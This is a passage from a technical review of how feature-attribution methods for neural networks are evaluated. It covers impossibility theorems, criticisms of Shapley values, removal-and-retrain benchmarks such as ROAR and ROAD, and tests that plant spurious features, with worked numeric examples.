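f(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ_k b_k · ∂f/∂b_k

where the second sum runs over all the biases. The second sum supplies what gradient times input leaves out, such as the bias of −1 in max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). The gradients and the bias terms together, which the paper calls full-gradients, have both properties. But they include a score for every bias as well as every pixel, and a person can't easily read that. For convolutional networks, Srinivas and Fleuret add up the bias scores as pictures to make a single map, FullGrad. They acknowledge that this is a saliency map again, so it can't have both properties either.

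### The same attribution for opposite behavior

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the conflict matters when people use attributions to answer questions. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise their score, a problem called recourse. An engineer may want to know whether changing a spurious feature would change the output. Both questions concern the model's behavior near one input.

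The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness here has its usual meaning rather than Srinivas and Fleuret's broader one. Linearity, as the argument uses it, concerns models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Each feature must then get the attribution that its own function would get alone. Together, the two properties fix the attributions of such a model:

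φ_j = u_j(x_j) − average of u_j over the baseline

where u_j is the function of feature j. Integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP satisfy both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional version unproved.

They treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user sees the attributions for one input and applies a rule to them, such as "answer yes if the attribution is positive". Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

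- Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the rule answers yes, among all the models for which yes is correct.
- Specificity is the lowest probability that it answers no, among all the models for which no is correct.

A user who ignores the attributions and answers yes with probability 0.7 has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The sum is 1 whatever probability the user picks. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule based on its attributions,

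sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The result assumes that the models are flexible enough to change far from the input without changing near it, and that the baseline puts some probability outside the neighborhood the question is about. Neural networks easily meet the first assumption, because a ReLU network's slope can change wherever one of its neurons switches on.

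Three small networks, each with one input feature, show how the proof works. The input is x = 1, the baseline is 0, and the question is whether raising x slightly would raise the output.

| Network | Near x = 1 | Output at 1 | Output at 0 | Attribution | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: max(0, x) | rises | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 3·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5) | falls | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C: 3 − 5·max(0, x) + 6·max(0, x − 0.5) | rises | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

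With only one feature, completeness determines the attribution. A and C are identical from 0.5 upward, but their attributions differ because C returns 3 at the baseline. By changing that value, we could give C any attribution without affecting its behavior near the input. A and B behave in opposite ways near the input but have the same attribution, so any rule that uses only the attribution must return yes with the same probability p for both. Its sensitivity is then at most p because of A, and its specificity is at most 1 − p because of B. With more features, we can adjust each feature's function in the same way, so knowing all the attributions doesn't help.

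The gradient distinguishes A from B because it depends only on what the network does at the input. For the same reason, it can't show that a rising output will start to fall if the input changes a little more.

All three attributions correctly measure the difference between the output at 1 and the output at 0. The user's mistake is to read them as predictions of what would happen if the feature changed. These predictions become more reliable as the baseline moves closer to the input. With a baseline of 0.9, the attributions of A and B are 0.1 and −0.1, and both have the right sign.

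### How often the sign is wrong

An attribution and a slope can have opposite signs even for a simple parabola, so the problem is not limited to models that nobody would train. For f(x) = 2x² − x at x = 1, with a baseline that is equally likely to be 0.8 or −0.8, the output is 1 and the average output over the baseline is (0.48 + 2.08)/2 = 1.28. The attribution is therefore −0.28, but the slope is +3. A user who slightly lowered the feature because of its negative attribution, hoping to raise the output, would reduce it instead.

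For every function of the form a·x² − x, the attribution at x = 1 is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.78. If a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 31% of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues state that the attribution's sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time if the baseline meets a certain condition. The condition printed in their appendix is too weak, because the derivation also relies on an unstated assumption that the baseline's mean is zero. A single baseline point at 0.8 meets the printed condition, but the attribution is then 0.36a − 0.2, and its sign is wrong only for a between 0.5 and 0.556, or about 2% of the time. This baseline is close to the input and always on the same side of it, so the average slope between the two is nearly the slope at the input. The error doesn't affect the main theorem,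 but this example shows how strongly the failure rate depends on the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained real networks repeatedly on tabular and image data, and measured how well attributions answered questions about recourse and spurious features. SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. This is more worrying for users than the theorem, because nobody designed these networks to be misleading. The gradient and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, did better on some of the tasks. Both can stay close to the input, so their results support the explanation that distant baselines cause the failures.

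### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. To find out whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, one can enter several higher incomes and read off the scores. For a question about many features at once, one draws random points near the input and checks them all. If a share p of the neighborhood has the property in question, the chance that n random points all miss it is

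(1 − p)^n

Finding an example with 90% probability takes about 230 runs for p = 1% and about 23,000 for p = 0.01%. Finding one settles the question, so this approach gives no false alarms.

A question about one feature takes a modest number of model runs, and computing SHAP values takes many runs anyway. The number grows quickly when the answer depends on a combination of features. If each of 20 features must fall in a particular half of its range, only about one point in a million qualifies.

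A more basic limitation of direct queries is that the engineer has to know what to ask, and one who has never suspected the snow in the wolf pictures won't ask about it. For a photograph, the engineer would also need a realistic version of the picture without snow, which again raises the problem of choosing a replacement for a missing feature. Attributions may still help the engineer think of questions, but the evidence from Bilodeau and colleagues is against treating them as the answer.

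### Shapley values and irrelevant features

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with explanations from formal logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva found that irrelevant features can have large Shapley values and that relevant ones can have a value of zero.

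Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example with four features that are each 0 or 1. Their classifier is a decision tree, but its truth table amounts to a simple rule: the output is 1 if x1 is 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0. Fixing x2, x3 and x4 at 0 guarantees this, so x1 is irrelevant. Changing any one of the other three features to 1 would flip the output. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the Shapley values are

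x1: 0.172, and x2, x3 and x4: −0.120 each

so the one irrelevant feature has the largest value in absolute terms.

The Shapley value of 0.172 comes from averaging over situations in which the other features are still unknown. In many of these situations x1 matters, although it doesn't once the others are known to be 0. For example, only three of the 16 inputs give an output of 1, and x1 is 0 in all three, so learning only that x1 = 0 raises the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8.

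This differs from the case of g(x1, x2) = max(0, 2x1 − 1), where x2 never affects the output and marginal Shapley values correctly give it zero. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an early paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko promise a contribution of zero to any feature without influence on the prediction. This is true if "influence" means influence on the model's output for at least some input, but not if it means influence on the particular prediction being explained, which is how most readers would understand it.

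Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common such cases are by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, each at all 16 inputs. The middle column of the table gives the share of functions with the problem at one or more inputs. The last column gives the number of cases divided by the roughly one million predictions.

| Problem | Functions | Cases per 100 predictions |
|---|---|---|
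| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value | 99.7% | 74.6 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0 |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.9% | 4.1 |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% | 0.2 |

The paper emphasizes the percentages for functions, but a user looks at one prediction at a time. For a single prediction, it is rare for the wrong feature to top the list, but some misranking is fairly common. Neither column describes trained networks, because most possible functions are ones that no real dataset would produce. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misranking can occur with any number of yes-or-no features, but leaves open how often it does. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to regression models, so the problem isn't limited to outputs that jump between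 0 and 1.

Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the SHAP software with exact Shapley values and found that the two almost never even ranked the features in the same order. Part of the difference may come from the baseline, since they computed the exact values with all inputs equally likely, while SHAP normally averages over a sample of data.

### Replies to the criticism

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a feature of the greatest importance to a prediction can have a Shapley value of zero, and that it is hard to imagine how the value could then be interpreted without misleading people. This is its answer to the objection that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't prove either wrong.

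The answer is persuasive for someone who wants to know what would change a prediction. Relevance has its own problems as a way to rank features, however, because a feature is either relevant or not. Suppose the output is 1 if x1 is 1, or if x2 to x20 are all 1, and every feature is currently 1. Then x1 is sufficient alone, and the other 19 features are sufficient together, so all 20 are relevant. But with random inputs, x2 to x20 are all 1 only about once in 500,000 times. The Shapley values give x1 about 90% of the credit, which seems a better summary. Relevance is also open to the usual complaint about marginal SHAP, because it is based on every possible combination of values, including ones that never occur.

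The critics have since moved some way toward Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (2025) still rejects the existing definition and software, but it keeps the Shapley formula and changes the quantity that the formula divides among the features. One option is to give a set of features a value of 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. In the example with four features, x1 then gets zero and the others get a third each. These scores are hard to compute, because proving that a set is sufficient means ruling out every counterexample. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still argues for logic-based methods where the stakes are high.

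Molnar gives a more general defense in the essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* He accepts many of the criticisms of SHAP, permutation importance and partial dependence plots, but mostly as guidance for research. He objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that people shouldn't use a method until someone has defined perfectly what it measures. His objection is reasonable for an analyst who uses SHAP to form a hypothesis and then checks it, but less convincing for a bank that gives rejected applicants a list of SHAP values as the reasons for their refusal.

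### From the worst case to trained models

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that every rule fails for some model. It doesn't show how often a rule fails for the models people train, and knowing more about the model can restore the guarantee. If a network's output can only rise as a feature rises, and the feature's baseline values lie below its current value, integrated gradients and marginal SHAP cannot give the feature a negative attribution. Networks A and B could not both have outputs that only rise with the feature. Some lenders and insurers impose this kind of restriction on their models for other reasons.

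Other theorems show when attributions recover a model exactly. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it*, describes a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg about an extension of Shapley values that also scores combinations of up to n features. If the model has no interactions among more than n features, these scores recover its components exactly. Ordinary Shapley values are the case n = 1, so they are exact for models that are sums of functions of single features.

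But this guarantee is limited. Network B is a function of one feature, and its attribution of 1 equals the component's value at that input but does not show that the output is falling. Seeing the slope requires attributions at several values of x, and the difference between two of them is just the difference between two outputs of the network. For networks with many interacting features, the guarantee requires a score for every combination of features, which soon becomes impractical. According to Hullman, von Luxburg concludes that the guarantees hold for models simple enough to understand without them.

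Other impossibility results concern groups of models. For example, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that rankings of correlated features can't be faithful, stable and complete at once. The theorems don't establish how often attributions fail for a single trained network, so experiments have to measure it. Results from the networks that Bilodeau and colleagues trained suggest that the failure rate can be high for questions about small changes to the input, at least with the baselines they used.

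## Tests that remove the features ranked important

The most direct way to test an explanation of a trained network is to remove the features it ranks highest and see whether the output falls. Much of the dispute about these tests is over what to replace the removed features with.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve takes three steps:

1. Sort the pixels of an image from the highest attribution to the lowest.
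2. Replace them with zeros in that order, a small share at a time, and run the network after each step.
3. Plot the probability of the originally predicted class against the share of pixels removed.

If the ranking is good, the deletion curve falls quickly and the area under it is small. An insertion curve starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most important first, so a good ranking gives a large area. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score.

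Suppose a photograph of a wolf has four patches. A and B both show snow, C shows the animal's head and D shows a tree. The output for "wolf" is

0.6·max(a, b) + 0.3·c + 0.1·d

where each letter is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The table compares two rankings, A-B-C-D and A-C-D-B. Each patch takes up a quarter of the horizontal axis, so the area is simply the average of the four outputs.

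| Curve and ranking | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A-B-C-D | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Deletion, A-C-D-B | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.575 |
| Insertion, A-B-C-D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.775 |
| Insertion, A-C-D-B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.875 |

The first ranking scores better on deletion because the output stays high until both snow patches are gone. The second scores better on insertion because one snow patch is enough to raise the output and the other adds nothing. Møller and colleagues treat the areas under the two curves as equivalent if both curves use the same replacement. But their formula for deletion removes the least important features first, although their description says otherwise, and the equivalence doesn't hold for the usual order, which removes the most important first.

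Sometimes no ranking is best at every step. For example, hiding patch C may lower the output more than hiding any other single patch, while the best pair to hide is A and B. A single ranking can be best throughout only if the best set of each size contains the best smaller set. Møller and colleagues state this condition for the insertion curve and call it monotonicity. They consider it unrealistic for many real models, but note that anyone who draws a single saliency map implicitly assumes it.

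### Why the output may fall anyway

A photograph with half its pixels set to zero is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output may fall even if the missing pixels were unimportant. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Sara Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant color, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

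They also simulated data with 16 features:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depends on whether z is positive, and z affects only four of the 16 features. The noise η affects all the features, and each feature also has its own separate noise, ε. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. When they retrained the model after each removal, accuracy stayed high until only the four informative features were left.

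The ranking that Hooker and colleagues treat as correct in this example is true to the data, in the sense of the first section, but not necessarily to the model. A linear model can use the uninformative features to cancel the shared noise. In a smaller version with x1 = z + η and x2 = η, the model x1 − x2 recovers z exactly, although x2 is unrelated to z. Removing x2 harms this model because the model depends on it.

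### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned retraining into a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average color.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images and average their accuracy on the altered test images.

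Lower accuracy after the top-ranked pixels are removed indicates a better ranking. The benchmark used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (about 50,000 photographs of birds) and Food-101 (about 100,000 photographs of dishes). It compared the saliency methods with two controls that don't depend on the network: a random ranking and an edge detector. The researchers created 540 altered datasets. Some of these kept the top-ranked pixels and removed the rest, but that variant hardly distinguished the methods.

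The table gives the accuracy, in percent, after removal of the top 90%.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
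| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. According to the paper, this was true at every level of removal, but its figures put guided backpropagation slightly ahead of random at 10%. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse still on the two smaller datasets. On Birdsnap, removing the 90% of features it ranked highest lowered accuracy only to 65.0%. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, did far better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, score relatively low on removal tests despite their solid theory.

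The poor results depend partly on the signs of the attributions. The rankings ran from the most positive score to the most negative, so the last 10% of pixels had the most negative scores, and these pixels may matter a great deal to the network. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, which ranks pixels by absolute value, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did slightly better than random. For guided backpropagation, the improvement was 8.4 percentage points at 90% removal. In the randomization tests, however, integrated gradients did better with signed scores. A method can therefore pass one test with signed scores and the other with unsigned scores, so a result applies only to the version tested.

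Retraining can also change which method looks better. Guided backpropagation beat the gradient when Binder and colleagues blurred the top-ranked regions without retraining, but it did worse than the gradient on ImageNet with retraining, as the table above shows.

### What retraining measures

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the saliency maps explain. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been irrelevant, or other pixels may have contained the same information.

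Redundancy can make the test useless. In the example from the section on feature importance, g(x1, x2) = max(0, 2x1 − 1) uses only x1. If x1 always equals x2, removing either one and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, so the correct ranking and its reverse get the same score. Neighboring pixels in photographs are also highly redundant, which is why networks could still classify most ImageNet pictures with 90% of the pixels missing. Hooker and colleagues respond that testing several levels of removal should reveal redundant features, because accuracy should drop suddenly once the last of them is removed. But this wouldn't show which of them the original network used.

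The hole left by the removed pixels can carry information too. If a saliency map outlines a bird and the test removes those pixels, a new network could learn to recognize the species from the shape of the hole. Accuracy would then stay high because the ranking was good. A random mask gives no such clue, which may partly explain why some methods did worse than random.

### Blurry maps score better

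Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a workshop paper, show that ROAR can also reward a map for its shape alone. Their argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem which holds that processing a signal can't add information about where it came from. If A is a saliency map of image X, Ã is a blurred copy of it, and Z stands for the network and the saliency method, then

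I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where I(Z; A | X) measures how much the map reveals about Z to someone who already has the image. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't make the map more informative about the network.

Processing a map can nevertheless improve its ROAR score. In the proof, the features x1 and x2 are independent coin flips and the label equals x1. The original map ranks x1 or x2 first depending on Z, so it reveals Z completely. A processing step replaces it with a fixed map that always ranks x1 first and so reveals nothing about Z. Removing the fixed map's top feature always destroys the label information, whereas removing the original map's top feature sometimes removes x2 and leaves that information intact. The fixed map therefore gets the better score.

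Song and colleagues also tested two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs. One removed scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle of the same total area, and neither mask depended on the network. With half of the image removed, retrained networks reached an accuracy of 71.0% for scattered pixels but only 28.2% for the rectangle.

They then blurred the maps from several saliency methods and two controls, using CUB-200 and two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that spreads each local maximum to its neighbors improved it in 74. How much a map varied from one pixel to the next explained 82 to 95% of the differences in accuracy between methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Blurring did not help Grad-CAM, presumably because its maps are already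 coarse.

A better score after blurring can be correct, because gradient maps are noisy and averaging nearby pixels may rank the regions more accurately even though it discards detail. The result for random rectangles is more damaging to the test because the rectangles contain no information about the network.

The shape of the maps may also partly explain why VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did well. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. At 50% removal, VarGrad lowered accuracy on Birdsnap by 18 percentage points more than random pixels did, while the random rectangles lowered it on CUB-200 by 43 points more. At 10% removal, the differences were 18 points for VarGrad and 10 for the rectangles. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training differ, but it suggests that VarGrad does locate important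 regions and that small removals are a fairer test of this.

### ROAD, an attempted repair

According to Song and colleagues, Rong and colleagues identified the problem with informative holes in 2022 and proposed ROAD, short for "remove and debias", to reduce it. ROAD fills each removed region with a noisy blend of its surroundings, which makes the hole harder to recognize. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* computes it on the original network, without retraining:

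ROAD = (1/|K|) · Σ_k [F(x without the lowest-ranked share k) − F(x without the highest-ranked share k)]

where F is the probability of the class and K is a set of shares, here 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A good ranking gives a high score because removing its lowest-ranked pixels does little and removing its highest-ranked pixels does a lot. Subtracting one output from the other also cancels damage that affects both images equally.

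With shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, the ranking A-B-C-D in the wolf example scores

[(0.9 − 1.0) + (0.6 − 0.4) + (0.6 − 0.1)] / 3 = 0.2

while A-C-D-B scores 0.07. The formula uses only the order of the attributions, so a map that gives one patch nearly all the credit scores the same as one that gives all four nearly equal credit, as long as the order is the same.

Blurry maps still have an advantage under ROAD. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with it, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons and spreading the maxima improved it in 76. ROAD fills in the removed pixels more smoothly, but the saliency map still determines the shape of the removed area.

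### High scores for empty maps and trained maps

A simple way to check any removal test is to use it to score a map that contains no information. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* did this with three trivial maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, two of them from the 2020s. One of the tests was Average Drop, which multiplies an image by its map, darkening low-scoring regions, and measures how far the class probability falls, with a smaller drop being better. A map of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score.

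A combined metric, ADCC, is meant to prevent this by also penalizing maps that highlight too much of the image and maps that change when recomputed on the masked image. But a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and another at 1 scored about as well as real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC. This map only dims the image by half, which probably has little effect on the prediction. All three trivial maps scored low on ROAD. On synthetic images whose correct maps are known, Average Drop also agreed least with those maps.

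Møller and colleagues trained a network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion curves. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a second network that reads its internal activations and predicts a ranking of the pixels. During training, the program draws a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. It rewards the second network if the classifier still gives its original class a high probability. Choosing the top k pixels has no useful gradient, so the program adds random noise to the ranking scores and uses a smooth approximation of the choice.

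On 1,000 photographs and four classifiers, the average difference between the areas under the insertion and deletion curves was 0.49 for Ra-NEM, 0.42 for RISE, 0.37 for integrated gradients and 0.29 for the gradient. Ra-NEM came first on three of the classifiers and fifth on VGG-16. It also needed the fewest pixels to change the prediction, with 17% of the image on ResNet-50 compared with 24% for RISE.

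A high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness for Ra-NEM than for the other methods, because Ra-NEM was trained on almost the same quantity that the test measures. Its training included the zeros and blur used in the final scoring. If the partly hidden images mislead the classifier, the second network can learn to exploit this. Counting the pixels needed to change a prediction is a related removal test, so it provides little independent confirmation. Ra-NEM also passes a weight randomization test, but this is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

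Møller and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that the results of removal tests depend on what replaces the removed features, the number of steps and the order of removal. In their own test on the ConvNeXt network, Ra-NEM scored 0.47 with zeros and 0.26 with blur, while RISE scored 0.27 and 0.20. The ranking of the three methods they compared stayed the same, but the gap between Ra-NEM and RISE was 0.20 with zeros and only 0.06 with blur.

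### Results on newer networks

Most of the original tests used convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight image networks, seven of which were transformers or hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks. One of their removal tests, Faithfulness Correlation, replaces random sets of pixels and correlates each set's total attribution with the resulting change in output. They used 20 sets per image, each containing 224 pixels, or less than half a percent of the image.

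The average scores lay between −0.07 and 0.09 for every method on every network, where 1 would be perfect. In a statistical test across the eight networks, no method scored consistently higher than the others (p = 0.57). The scores for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is what you would expect for correlations based on 20 pairs of unrelated numbers. With these settings, the feature-removal test can't be used to choose a method for a particular prediction.

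Removing a larger share of the image gave somewhat clearer results. Faithfulness Estimate replaces 448 pixels at a time and correlates their attributions with the changes in output. Grad-CAM scored highest on the convolutional ResNet-50 (0.23) but scored −0.09 on the transformer MaxViT-S, where the plain gradient scored highest (0.31). For the 11 methods that work on every network, the paper's figures give a rank correlation between ResNet-50 and each of the other seven networks that ranges from −0.31 (MobileViT) to 0.58 (EfficientViT-B1). The ranking on a convolutional network is therefore a poor guide to the ranking on a transformer, although the differences between methods on this test were not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

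Nishankar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured whether the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35. Grad-CAM succeeded on 98% of images with ResNet-50 but on only 55% with EfficientViT-B2, below the roughly 60% expected from a random pixel. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which omits the softmax and needs less computation. Its final activations vary much less across the image than those of another transformer they examined, and the peak of the Grad-CAM map often lands off the object. Locating the object isn't the same as being faithful, but a failure this large on one type of network is a reason for caution.

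A companion paper, *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to these newer transformers and compares the result with 14 other methods on ten networks. It argues that the correlations are near zero because the networks are robust, so hiding a small region barely changes the output and leaves little for the attributions to predict. The two papers share a lead author and many figures, so neither is independent confirmation of the other. They also give different sample sizes for what appear to be the same correlations, 1,000 images in one and 100 in the other. With 1,000 images, chance would move the average by only about 0.007, so scores as large as 0.09 may not be pure noise.

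*HiLRP* instead uses two other checks, one of which is whether the relevance scores add up to the class score, as completeness requires. The paper applied AttnLRP to five newer transformers without special rules for their architecture. The scores added up to about three times the class score on one network and to zero on the other four. The pointing test missed this problem because the highest-scoring pixel was still on the object in 80 to 98% of images. HiLRP's sums were between 13% and 77% of the class score, which is better but still far from complete at the level of pixels.

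The other check compares each method's scores with Shapley values estimated for larger segments of the image. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On the other two networks tested, the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. Estimating Shapley values also requires hiding parts of the image, so this check still depends on what replaces them. But it hides many segments at once, which is a large enough change to affect even a robust network's output.

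These results show why it is hard to choose how much to remove. If a test removes too little, a robust network's output hardly changes, and if it removes a lot, the image no longer resembles the training data.

### Training a model for removal

Another way to make removal fair is to train the model on incomplete inputs from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, apply this idea to a language model called Steerling-8B. For each piece of training text, the program draws a number t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token with a special mask token with probability t. The model learns to restore the missing tokens by minimizing

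L = average of [−(1/|M|) · Σ_(i in M) log p(x_i | masked text)]

where M is the set of masked positions and p is the probability the model gives to the original token. The mask thus comes to mean "no information here". To explain a prediction, one can then use occlusion, masking one token at a time and recording the change in the output's score. The mask is a replacement that the model has met throughout training. Most language models learn only to predict the next token and never see such gaps, so their response to one may be arbitrary. Madsen and colleagues argue that no analysis after training can fully correct this. They credit earlier work with using masks when fine-tuning a finished model, and extend the idea to the main training run.

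Masked training is like doing ROAR's retraining in advance, but the same model makes the predictions and undergoes the test, which avoids the objection that ROAR tests a different network. Steerling-8B was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B also has other constraints for interpretability, so this gap doesn't isolate masking's effect on performance.

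Training with random masks doesn't prepare a network equally well for every removal test, because a test that removes only the most important words may produce patterns of gaps that are rare in training. Redundancy also remains a problem, as it does for occlusion in general. If a text gives the same fact twice, both mentions may score zero. A network already trained without masks must be fine-tuned with them before removal is a fair test, and the explanations then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

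## Tests on models with a known answer

The result of a removal test depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a spurious feature in the training data, such as a watermark on every picture of one class, so that an accurate network has to use it. After training, they verify that the network does use the feature and check whether the explanation highlights its known location.

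Verifying that a network uses the planted signal is difficult, because the network may rely on the rest of the picture instead if that is enough to predict the label.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) divides the bugs that an explanation might reveal into three classes. Data contamination means faulty training inputs or labels. Model contamination means faulty weights, for example after someone resets a layer by accident. Test-time contamination means inputs unlike the training data.

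To contaminate the data, they pasted every bird onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. On pictures of sky or bamboo alone, the network still gave the matching answer 97% of the time. They then used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare each saliency map with two masks. The plain mask assigns all importance to the background. The weighted mask also multiplies the background by the map that the same method produces for the background alone.

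| Method | Plain mask | Weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal this bug. But the weighted mask is a lenient standard because it compares two maps of nearly the same picture, so a method that only traced edges would probably score well too. VarGrad scores best with the weighted mask and almost worst with the plain one. Guided backpropagation scores about as well as the gradient, although its maps barely depend on the class.

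The methods did worse on the other bugs. When 10% of the training labels were wrong, the map of a mislabeled picture looked much like the map from a network trained with the correct label (SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99). Both networks may have been responding to the same dog in the picture, so the similarity isn't necessarily a fault in the maps. To simulate test-time contamination, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70 with those of a network trained on clothing, but the rank correlation was 0.001. A person comparing the two maps would see a resemblance even though they ranked the pixels' importance in unrelated orders.

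The same paper includes a study of 54 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning. They played quality testers at a company that sells a dog breed classifier. For each version of the classifier, they saw pictures, predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how ready it was to be sold. One version had learned to recognize each breed from the background of the picture, such as a canyon for beagles.

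| Average rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal classifier | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Classifier that used backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

Participants who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps were more doubtful of the faulty classifier than of the normal one, though some still recommended it. Those who saw integrated gradients maps rated the faulty classifier slightly higher than the normal one. Participants rejected the versions with random labels or a reset layer much more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The study had no group that saw predictions without maps, so it couldn't measure how much the maps helped.

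### Forcing the network to use the signal

The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the network could use the background, but not that it ignored the animal. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate on the background alone, the animal alone, and both together. Some credit for the animal may therefore have been correct, but scoring against the plain mask would count it as an error. Zhou and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier benchmark by Yang and Kim (2019), *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, which had found that some methods are more likely than others to highlight unimportant features.

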